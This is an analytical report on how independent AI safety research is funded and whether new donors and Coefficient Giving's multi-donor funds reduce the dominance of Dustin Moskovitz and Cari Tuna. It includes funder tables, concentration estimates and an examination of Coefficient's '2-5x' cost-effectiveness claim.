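# Will new donors and multi-donor funds end one funder's dominance in AI safety?

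## How is independent AI safety research funded, and how did one funder come to dominate?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this research and pay for it themselves. Independent researchers work in nonprofit laboratories, universities and training programmes, and depend largely on donations. For most of the past decade, the largest share of those donations has come from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They give mainly through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

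### Who does the work outside the companies, and why it needs gifts

Redwood Research and Epoch AI are small nonprofit laboratories with their own staff. Redwood designs safeguards that should hold even when a model tries to get round them, a line of work that the UK government's AI Security Institute has since taken up. Epoch AI, which started in 2022, gathers public data on computing power and on trends in AI models. Percy Liang, an academic at Stanford, built Cybench, a set of tests of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and BlueDot Impact train new researchers. MATS pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot has taught online courses to more than 4,500 people. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, lists all five among the organisation's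 past grantees.

Some people work without an institution. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, describes one example in *Regranting in 2026*. Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received $25,000 in July 2023, enough for another six months. He used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying the inner workings of language models, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK institute.

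Little independent AI safety research can be sold. Epoch's data are useful to governments and journalists, but a company that collected them would have trouble charging for them. Once a safety method is public and anyone may copy it, whoever paid for it gets only a small part of the benefit. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's chief executive and president, gave weak commercial incentives as a main reason for philanthropists to step in. Governments contribute money too. Some safety work can be sold. Theorem, which develops tools that check whether AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up, because people will pay for code that works. But a research agenda, meaning a line of research with its own assumptions about the problem and how to work on it, may produce only theory, warnings or public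 data, which can rarely be sold.

### One grant, three roles

In 2019 some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the side project $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites it as an example of how early bets compound.

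Saying that Open Philanthropy gave the students' programme $250,000 leaves out the donor. The programme was the grantee, which receives the money and does the work. Open Philanthropy was the grantmaker, whose staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend which ones to fund. The donor is whoever provides the money, and for the great bulk of Open Philanthropy's grants that has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

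The split is also a legal one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that the company would employ staff but make no grants directly. It would generally send its recommendations to a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity that holds donated money until the donor recommends where it goes), which would pay. Good Ventures has described itself as having no full-time staff and relying on Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell for research and recommendations.

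Good Ventures can still decline to fund projects that Coefficient Giving rates as outstanding, and sometimes does. Coefficient Giving cites some conservative groups that work on AI policy as an example. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

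Donors can also fund AI safety through regranting, in which they supply the money and individuals spend it on their own judgement. In August 2023 four people with budgets from Manifund, including the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that had no other funding yet. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which in 2026 won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant to date. Manifund, which was raising money when it made the calculation, estimates that its stake has grown 53-fold and that the Timaeus grant alone would repay its whole regranting budget so far. The 53-fold growth reflects how much the field's largest grantmaker was willing to give, and doesn't directly measure what the research found.

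### How Open Philanthropy became the largest funder

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. Moskovitz and Tuna set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy. The same year, GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, a division that could consider any cause and any kind of project, and Good Ventures became its partner. The division took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became a separate company in June 2017. From the start, it focused on a few very rich donors, while GiveWell served donors of all sizes, and it accepted much more debatable bets than GiveWell did.

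In practice, Good Ventures paid for most of the project's running costs and most of the grants it identified, according to GiveWell. When the project became independent, Moskovitz and Tuna also took two of the five seats on its board. So the grantmaker was separate from the donor, with its own staff and methods, but it never operated at arm's length from it.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Few other philanthropists took an interest. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years, which sounded bold then. The staff had no settled view of what would help. As late as 2020 their head of AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, was unsure whether tighter regulation would lower or raise the risk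 of catastrophe. So they paid for academic research, institutions that could study policy, and training for new people, and they gave grantees considerable freedom. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that many of these grantees disagreed with one another about what the danger was, and that Open Philanthropy intended this.

Attempts to bring in a second large donor had little success. Open Philanthropy announced a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but ended it after prosecutors charged him. It had already told a few grantees that part of their money would come from Delo, but later reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had covered all of it. A rival funder launched in 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but collapsed along with the exchange that November.

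Spending figures up to 2024 are out of date because the sums have since grown several times over. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations for 2025 at $409 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder. The best figure for 2024 covers only technical research. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put it at roughly $50 million, and a year later Coefficient Giving put it at $46 million. About $25 million went to better tests of what AI agents can do.

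Open Philanthropy's $46 million for technical work is a smaller share of the field than the word "dominance" suggests. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, so $46 million is about a tenth at most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $41 million in 2024 across all the causes it supports, mostly to reduce extreme risks from AI. These totals do not cover the same things, though. Open Philanthropy's technical figure leaves out policy work and training programmes, which it paid for from other teams' budgets. Its public grants database also generally omits grants that other donors made on its advice. Any estimate of one funder's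 share of the field depends on which of these grants are counted.

The 2024 figure also shows how a large funder's internal problems can affect the whole field. Berger later judged that technical spending had been too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and thought his team had been late to notice that more capable models made safety experiments more fruitful. A search for an experienced outsider to run the technical programme had failed. One unfilled post would have mattered less in a field with several funders of similar size. Coefficient Giving has since said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller pool with several donors, was making technical grants independently at the time.

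### Why dominance might matter for the research itself

A laboratory that gets most of its income from one funder has a reason not to change its research agenda in a direction that the funder thinks mistaken, even if the funder makes no threats. The staff have salaries to meet, and a proposal close to the last grant is the safer one to write. A researcher who comes to doubt the approach can expect to lose the main source of money and has few other places to ask. The effect is hard to measure because nobody sees the projects that never started. Open Philanthropy did pay people who disagreed with it. It funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people to make biological weapons, and it gave the top prize in an AI risk essay contest to a paper that challenged its own thinking. This is evidence of tolerance, but only of disagreement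 that the funder had noticed and found interesting. Grantees seem to want more protection than a funder's good intentions can give, and many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees try to keep any single source to a minority of their income. A new donor's dollar can therefore let a grantee accept about another dollar from Good Ventures that it would otherwise have had to turn down.

### Three levels at which dominance can weaken

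Whether a new donor makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna depends on what one counts. One can look at who provides the money, who has the final say on whether a project gets funded, or who found the project, investigated it and judged it worth funding. These are often different people.

In 2015 Kaitlyn Trigger and Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, committed $750,000 over two years to Open Philanthropy's work. A tenth went towards running costs, and the remaining $675,000 was for grants identified through Open Philanthropy's process. The expectation was that the money would be spread evenly across all of those grants (Karnofsky, 2015, *Co-funding Partnership with Kaitlyn Trigger and Mike Krieger*). Trigger planned to spend around two days a week in the office and to join team meetings. A list of donors would have shown Good Ventures and a second, unrelated couple, but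 Open Philanthropy still chose the grants, so a project its staff had turned down would have gained nothing from the couple's money.

In 2026, besides funding Coefficient Giving's recommendations, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, where twelve part-time recommenders assess the applications. According to Manifund's bulletin, he is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the round recommended, and Tallinn is paying the other $34.10 million. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme with its own evaluators. These gifts made the field's funding more concentrated, since nearly half the money in a round that Tallinn used to fund alone now comes from the donor who was already the largest. Decisions about grants became less concentrated, because people who do not work for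 Coefficient Giving are assessing projects with his money, and researchers whom Coefficient's staff have rejected can apply elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. It typically suggests grants for them to make themselves rather than asking them to contribute to a pooled fund. Donors can refuse a suggestion, so they make the final decision, but the suggestions still come from one team, and a donor with no staff and little time will usually have no other list to compare them with. In 2024, about 15 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed, across all its causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger concluded that it was becoming wrong to picture a single funder making top-down decisions, because these donors bring their own preferences and limits. He is right that the money comes from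 more than one funder and partly right about the decisions, but the 15 per cent figure does not measure how much of the analysis the donors did themselves.

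## How concentrated is the funding in 2026?

Manifund keeps a running count of who provides the money, which is easier to count than who decides where it goes. Its bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists 13 funders, with how much each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. A listed funder can be a foundation spending its own money, an adviser to rich donors, a pooled fund or a regranting platform, so the same dollar sometimes passes through two of them. The percentages below are shares of each year's total.

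| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 expected, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 (72.2%) | 1,000 (54.0%) | Its stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 (13.5%) | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 (10.6%) | 200 (10.8%) | Target in hiring material, since removed |
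| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 (5.3%) | 100 (5.4%) | Its stated ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation, a British pool with over a dozen donors | No figure | 100 (5.4%) | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 (6.2%) | 64 (3.5%) | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 (2.4%) | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 (2.6%) | 40 (2.2%) | Private communication to Manifund |
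| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 (1.8%) | 20 (1.1%) | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 (0.6%) | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, from the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | 10 (0.5%) | A €50 million pledge spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 (1.1%) | 8 (0.4%) | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a year |
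| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 (0.2%) | 4 (0.2%) | Mostly money left in the old fund |
| Total | 566.2 | 1,852 | |

### How far the share fell, and why

Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566.2 million in AI safety funding in 2025, or 72 per cent. For 2026, it expects to supply $1 billion of $1.852 billion, or 54 per cent.

The effective number of funders also reflects how the rest of the money is divided. It is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, and it equals the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. For 2025, Coefficient's squared share is 0.522 and the other seven funders' squared shares add up to 0.019, so the sum is 0.541 and the effective number is 1.85. For 2026, the sum is 0.292 plus 0.038, or 0.330, and the effective number is 3.03. The thirteen funders in 2026 are therefore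 about as concentrated as three equal ones. Very small funds hardly affect the result. If the Transformative AI Fund closed, the effective number would drop by about 0.01.

Coefficient's share fell almost entirely because the 2026 data include new rows. Among the eight funders with figures for both years, its share fell from 72 per cent to 70 per cent ($1,000 million of $1,436 million), as the other seven grew by a factor of 2.8 against Coefficient's 2.4. The remaining $416 million for 2026 comes from five rows that show a zero or a blank for 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of it. Without the Foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62 per cent and the effective number is 2.4. About half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from one organisation, whose figure is an estimate. The gap in dollars between Coefficient and the next largest funder has widened from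 $349 million to $750 million.

### How solid the figures are

Manifund calls its numbers best guesses from public information. Only its estimates for BlueDot and itself start from grants already made in 2026. Its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation starts from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience, its programme for protecting society from AI risks. By November the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants. The $100 million for Macroscopic is the most it plans to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare.

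Manifund's estimates have changed a lot since its July edition. In July, it expected Longview to direct $350 million in 2026, a figure it reached by doubling the rise in a total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. By November it had switched to the $200 million target. Had it kept the July figure, Coefficient's share would now be 50 per cent. Over the same months Manifund roughly doubled its estimates for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and for Lightcone Commons, and added Astralis. The July figures put Coefficient at about 56 per cent of $1.8 billion, so the revisions nearly cancelled out, though there was no reason to expect that.

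Manifund also runs a database of individual grants, drawn from funders' own lists, US tax filings and recipients' disclosures. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warns that AI assigns most of the cause-area labels and may get them wrong, and that the database uses best guesses for funders that do not report. It records $25 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while the bulletin expects $40 million. Itemised grants make up only 9 per cent of the money the database records for that fund.

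### Double counting, blanks and missing grants

Some money appears in two rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund granted $2.77 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first round of Lightcone Commons and probably also appears in the row for its successor. BlueDot's grants come partly from a $25.6 million award that Coefficient made in 2025, which Coefficient's row for that year presumably includes. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, these overlaps would come to about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the 2026 total, so Manifund is right that double counting doesn't change the overall picture.

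The missing 2025 figure for Astralis matters a little more. The foundation raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of which must have fallen in or near 2025. If it had spent $30 million that year, Coefficient's 2025 share would have been 69 per cent instead of 72, and the effective number of funders 2.0 instead of 1.85. The fall in concentration from 2025 to 2026 would then look somewhat smaller.

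A larger problem is that Coefficient's 2025 and 2026 figures measure different things. For 2025, Manifund added up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks generally. For 2026, it used Coefficient's plan. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Using $351 million for 2025 lowers Coefficient's share for that year to 69 per cent.

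Some of the committed money is for grants that cover several years. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three. If both grants are part of this year's billion, counting only one year of each would reduce it by about $80 million and lower Coefficient's share to 52 per cent. The same adjustment might reduce other rows too. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes by late September but had paid out less than $200 million, according to the trade publication Inside Philanthropy.

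Coefficient's public database accounts for much less than the billion. In the autumn it listed 88 grants for 2026 under the two funds, worth $286.9 million. Manifund found that it lacked the $160 million grant to Resolution, the Redwood grant, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, more than any other funder in the table expects to give all year. A reader who relied on the database would put Coefficient's share of 2026 funding at 25 per cent, which is far too low, and would think the field quite diverse.

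The opposite error is also possible, since the table may miss other funders. The low end of the 2024 total implied by Coefficient's climate comparison is $450 million, of which Coefficient gave $168 million and everyone else $282 million. Yet Manifund's table shows only $157 million from everyone else in 2025, when the field was growing. The two sources may define "AI safety" differently, or the table may omit donors who give quietly. If the others gave $282 million in 2025, Coefficient's share that year was 59 per cent. Manifund does leave out some small funders that it knows about, such as the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that made $7.08 million of grants in 2025, but adding that amount lowers Coefficient's share by less than one point.

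### Counting by donor

The table groups money by the organisation that distributes it. Grouping by donor adds Moskovitz's $34 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons to Good Ventures' money. Together they come to $1,034 million, or 56 per cent of the total, two points more than Coefficient's share. Jaan Tallinn's money comes to about $44 million, or 2.4 per cent, including $10 million that he offered Lightcone Commons on condition that others matched it. The effective number of donors is then about 2.9, or 3.0 if Longview and Astralis are treated as collections of many small donors, so the way the pools are split makes little difference.

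This count assumes that everything Coefficient hands out is Good Ventures' money, but more than $200 million of the just over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025 came from other donors. If the same fifth applied to its AI work in 2026, and if its billion includes grants that other donors make in their own names, Moskovitz and Tuna's share would be about 45 per cent. Neither condition is certain, and Coefficient does not break down its AI money by donor. The couple's share is therefore between 45 and 56 per cent, with the higher end more likely if Coefficient's billion covers only grants that Good Ventures pays for.

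For 2025 the correction is smaller. The $409 million comes from the public database, which mostly leaves out other donors' grants, and Tallinn was still the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. So, counted by donor, the couple's share fell from about 72 per cent to between 45 and 56 per cent.

### Government money, computing and the companies' own teams

Manifund leaves out most money that does not come from philanthropists. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as two funders in the table. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, is offering $5 million. Two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are jointly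 running AI Forge, with awards of about $1.5 million each, but Manifund gives no total for it.

The 2026 total rises by $90 million if it includes the whole Alignment Project (about $35 million), a fifth of Nvidia's promise ($50 million) and Mercor's offer. Coefficient's share then falls to 51 or 52 per cent. That is a generous count, because the Alignment Project's money will probably last more than a year and some of it is already in the table.

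Coefficient's share would fall below half if the total included another $58 million from other sources, and the AI companies' own safety teams surely cost more than that. Coefficient Giving reports that safety staff at the large companies can earn millions of dollars a year, so sixty people at $1 million each would be enough, before any spending on computing. There seems to be no reliable public total for these teams, so Coefficient's share with them included is unknown, though it could be far below half. This makes little difference to an independent laboratory, because it cannot apply for a company's payroll. Some outside researchers can use Nvidia's computing, but only in Britain, and it does not pay salaries.

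### Could another funder step in?

Coefficient's share of total funding doesn't show whether another funder could take over a particular grantee's grant if Coefficient stopped paying.

Other funders probably could not replace Coefficient's largest grants. The $160 million for Resolution equals four-fifths of everything Longview hoped to direct in 2026 and nearly two-thirds of the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation. No other funder in the table expects to give $160 million in the whole year. Longview also moves most of its money by recommending grants to donors, so it would have to persuade them first. Redwood's grant works out at more than $35 million a year, about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended across 88 grants in 2025. Macroscopic's largest grants are $15 million. Several funders together could perhaps replace the grant to one of these organisations, but the other funders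 in the table total $852 million, less than Coefficient's $1 billion, and that money already has other uses.

New money would also need people to investigate grants, and Coefficient Giving already describes staff time as the main limit on its own growth. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have the equivalent of 140 full-time people working on AI safety, with 75 of them at Coefficient, including a portion of its operations and communications staff.

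But a grantee that loses its main funder can also shrink. Epoch's new $68 million grant from Coefficient comes to nearly $23 million a year. It is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years, which averaged less than $8.5 million a year, an amount that Longview, Macroscopic or the OpenAI Foundation could plausibly cover. Coefficient has encouraged its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, more computing and higher salaries, so some of their dependence on it is recent. Epoch might have found a replacement without growing much if Coefficient had left in 2025, but if Coefficient leaves after Epoch has tripled its capacity, Epoch will probably have to lay off staff.

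How much grantees rely on Coefficient today is mostly unknown. Many top grantees try to keep any single source to a minority of their funding, but that doesn't show that they succeed. Coefficient's announcements for Resolution, Redwood and Epoch don't give the grantees' total budgets, so nobody can calculate Coefficient's share of their funding from them.

BlueDot is one of the few organisations with usable funding figures. Manifund reports that BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, according to its chief executive, and that Coefficient's $25.6 million grant covers three years. That grant is 36 per cent of the total, but Coefficient has since added another of unstated size, so its true share is higher. The original grant comes to about $8.5 million a year, which is still small enough for several other funders to replace.

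*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five funders that made commitments to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in 2025, but doesn't give the amount from each. They are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which a consortium of AI companies set up. The average grant that year was about $370,000 from Schmidt Sciences and about $390,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while the AI Safety Fund began with only a little over $10 million for all its grantees. If those three gave sums anywhere near their usual size, most of the $30 million came from Coefficient, the Georgetown centre or supporters that the announcement doesn't name. The Georgetown centre has itself received grants from Coefficient. Coefficient may well be FAR.AI's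 majority funder, though without the split this is a guess.

Some prominent organisations have run without money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. The forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, from late 2024, reported that the Center for AI Safety was getting no money from Open Philanthropy, and that METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, had not received any recently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the Center for AI Safety $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million. METR had enough money for the short term, but its computing costs were rising quickly. These examples show only that an organisation could run without the largest funder in late 2024, when the field was much smaller.

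Groups with budgets of a few million dollars have more possible funders. Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI, asked in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) for $2.4 million to maintain its baseline budget from mid-December 2026 to June 2027. Expansion would take $3.9 million. Macroscopic, Longview or Lightcone Commons could cover the smaller sum from this year's money if they liked the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to make an exception, because $2.4 million is more than four times the average grant in its 2026 main round.

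In September 2026 Coefficient closed its grant programme for people changing career, passed the work to BlueDot and gave it part of the money for the grants. BlueDot had started a similar programme in May, so for a few months people could apply to both. Manifund reports that BlueDot had made 95 career grants worth $5.65 million by 1 November.

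## What changed when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving?

On 18 November 2025 Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name and invited other donors to join its programmes. Until then its staff had worked mostly for Good Ventures. Berger, who wrote the announcement, hoped that other rich people would use the same staff and research instead of building their own foundations.

### Reasons for the change

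Berger mainly argued that many rich people intend to give but don't. He wrote that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away less than 5 per cent of their wealth, and that donors who hold back often say they aren't confident they can find outstanding projects. Coefficient's staff had already looked into thousands of projects and could share what they knew.

Tuna explained the change more in terms of timing. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, she said the team had spent its early years learning to give away her and Moskovitz's money. As the couple's giving neared the pace needed to use up their fortune, the team could take on other donors.

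The old name had also caused confusion. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director recalled that many people equated Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, and called this a fair assumption given how the organisation started. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff member's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that some journalists had thought the organisation was part of OpenAI.

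Little changed for the people who make AI grants. According to the forum post, the team that brings new people into the field now works under two funds instead of one programme, but its members, structure and work are the same. Good Ventures plans to keep increasing its giving, and Coefficient still picks causes by how important and neglected they are and how much progress money can buy.

The couple also kept their seats on the board. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four board members for the company that employs the grantmakers: Tuna, who chairs it, Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld. Moskovitz and Tuna had two of five seats in 2017, so their share has risen to half.

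### Who decides when a donor joins a fund

The main structural change is that programmes, which were internal divisions, became funds, which are pools that other donors can join to support one cause. Each fund has its own web page listing the contributors who agree to be named. Coefficient asks anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reported that Berger told the Associated Press there was no firm minimum, so the figure seems to be a guide.

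The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Open Philanthropy started in 2024 to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries, is the oldest of these pools and the best guide to how they run. According to Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds*, staff studied the damage that lead does, made small grants through GiveWell to see whether it could be reduced cheaply, and began writing a four-year strategy in 2023. Over the next year they gathered 12 donors, who together committed more than $125 million to the strategy. Coefficient Giving credits one donor, an earlier partner who had settled on lead independently, with proposing the pool.

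Open Philanthropy's own staff ran the fund. *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund* introduces the people in charge, one of whom already led the organisation's air quality work, and mentions that the organisation was hiring more grantmakers to help them. Coefficient has kept similar control over lead research that it funds through a partner. The Center for Global Development (2026), a Washington think tank, said in a call for proposals that its own panel would review applications and that the two organisations would choose together, but that Coefficient would give final approval and issue the grants.

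Pooled funds commonly leave grant decisions to staff, but some give their largest donors a vote. In Blue Meridian Partners, an American fund for young people and families in poverty, each donor who contributes at least $50 million over five years has one vote on investments, according to Stanford PACS's *Collaboration and Pooled Funding* (2020). Coefficient does not describe a similar vote for donors to its funds.

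Those donors do choose the cause. According to the forum post, they may divide their money between funds differently than Coefficient would think best, and Coefficient is comfortable with this. Someone who joins the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which covers most of Coefficient's AI work, decides that the money goes to AI, and Coefficient's staff decide which research agendas get it.

### Why Coefficient usually doesn't pool AI money

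Other donors can formally join the AI fund, but Coefficient Giving said it preferred to advise AI donors on their own giving. It said this in its October 2025 appeal for more AI safety funders, seven weeks before the renaming, when it was still Open Philanthropy. The November announcement allows for this by offering custom lists of grants to donors who want to decide for themselves, and in fields where Coefficient thinks a wider range of funders is especially important.

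Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes an unnamed private donor who looks through Coefficient's recommendations in AI safety and farm animal welfare and picks grants one at a time. Donors like this receive a list of recommendations every month, quarter or year. They can pay the grantees directly or let Coefficient handle the contracts, payments and reports.

Advised donors make the final decision, unlike donors to a pooled fund, but they choose only from what Coefficient recommends. Coefficient tailors its recommendations to where it thinks each donor's money will make the most difference, which depends partly on what Good Ventures will fund anyway.

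Some grantees can reach donors through more than one adviser. Forethought reported in its fundraising appeal that Longview and Coefficient had both evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. A donor who consults only Coefficient gets just one of those two opinions.

### How much outside money reached AI safety

Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, from over $100 million in 2024 to over $200 million in 2025. Its team for these donors grew from two people to ten. Tuna said that most of the partners do not belong to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and time, which Open Philanthropy has long supported. The new donors therefore probably have somewhat different values, even if they take the same advice.

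The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health causes. If "mostly" means more than half, less than about $150 million was left for everything else, including AI safety, farm animals and American economic policy. Even if all of that had gone to AI safety, it would have been less than a third of the $519 million Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and training over 2024 and 2025.

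The true figure could be far lower. If each of Coefficient's 20 or so AI donors gave $250,000 a year, the level at which it invites donors to get in touch, they would give only $5 million in total, though some surely give much more. The figure affects estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the field's money. The lowest estimate for 2026, 45 per cent, assumes that outsiders pay for a fifth of Coefficient's AI work, as they do across all its causes. In 2025 a fifth would have been $70 million to $80 million, or well over a third of all the outside money. That is possible, but more than half of the outside money went to global health, so little would have been left for other causes. Unless many AI donors joined in 2026, the couple's share is probably nearer the top of the range, 56 per cent.

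### The October 2025 case for more AI safety funders

Coefficient Giving gave four reasons why a new AI safety donor could do an unusual amount of good. One is that the donor can fund projects that Coefficient's staff rate highly but Good Ventures declines. This reason is the most concrete because Coefficient knows which projects they are.

Another reason is that lawmakers may judge a policy group by its backers, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets can use anyone's dollar equally well. A right-of-centre group benefits from funders known to be right-of-centre, and a group that lobbies in Brussels benefits from European ones. Some grantees also limit their reliance on any one source, so new money lets them accept more from Good Ventures. Coefficient has sometimes formalised this with matching offers.

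Coefficient also admitted that it had blind spots. It said that it and Good Ventures provided a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy, and that other donors could very likely fill valuable gaps. It had sometimes wished that other funders had made different bets from its own, for example when it was late to start on technical research. Its remaining reason was that the field had too little money for the risks it faces, so even known projects could use more.

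These reasons support different kinds of donor. Someone who wants to fund conservative policy groups that Good Ventures has declined can ask Coefficient for a list of them. But Coefficient can't list what it has overlooked, so someone who wants to fund that work needs another source of ideas. Coefficient partly recognises this in its appeal, where it welcomes the independent advice of Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and offers to introduce both to donors who want a pooled fund.

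### What the claim of "2-5x" rests on

Based on these four reasons, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that it believes are "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding goes to the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still makes, so its value is roughly what Good Ventures would achieve with one more dollar.

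The appeal gives no calculation for the range, and Coefficient could not easily measure it. In the November announcement, Berger wrote that when goals are hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a catastrophe, formal estimates for single grants are less informative, and staff rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking. His example was bioterrorism, but AI safety has the same difficulty. So the range is a judgement by experienced grantmakers about how good their unfunded options are.

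Two of the four reasons can't explain the multiple. A general shortage of money raises the value of Good Ventures' last dollar as much as anyone else's, and blind spots can't raise the value of grants that Coefficient already recommends. The remaining reasons are that Good Ventures won't fund some projects and that some grantees limit how much they take from it.

For a project that Good Ventures won't fund, the multiple is how much better the project is than the marginal grant. A multiple of two to five is plausible if Good Ventures declined the project for reasons unrelated to its quality, because then even an excellent project could be unfunded.

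The effect of a grantee's limit is easier to work out. Suppose a dollar does *v* times as much good at the grantee as in Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outsider's dollar does *v* worth of good directly and lets the grantee accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Moving that second dollar from the marginal grant gains *v* − 1, so the outsider's dollar is worth 2*v* − 1 in all. For this total to reach two, the grantee has to be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and for it to reach five, three times as good. If *v* is one, the second dollar adds nothing, because Good Ventures would have done just as much good with it elsewhere.

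Coefficient's claim that donors can achieve two to five times the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant is reasonable for the first few who follow its advice. The multiple should fall as more donors follow, because the best neglected projects get funded first. The claim would also fail for a donor who paid for something Good Ventures was about to fund. Good Ventures would then spend the saved money on its marginal grant, so the donor would have achieved about as much as that grant does.

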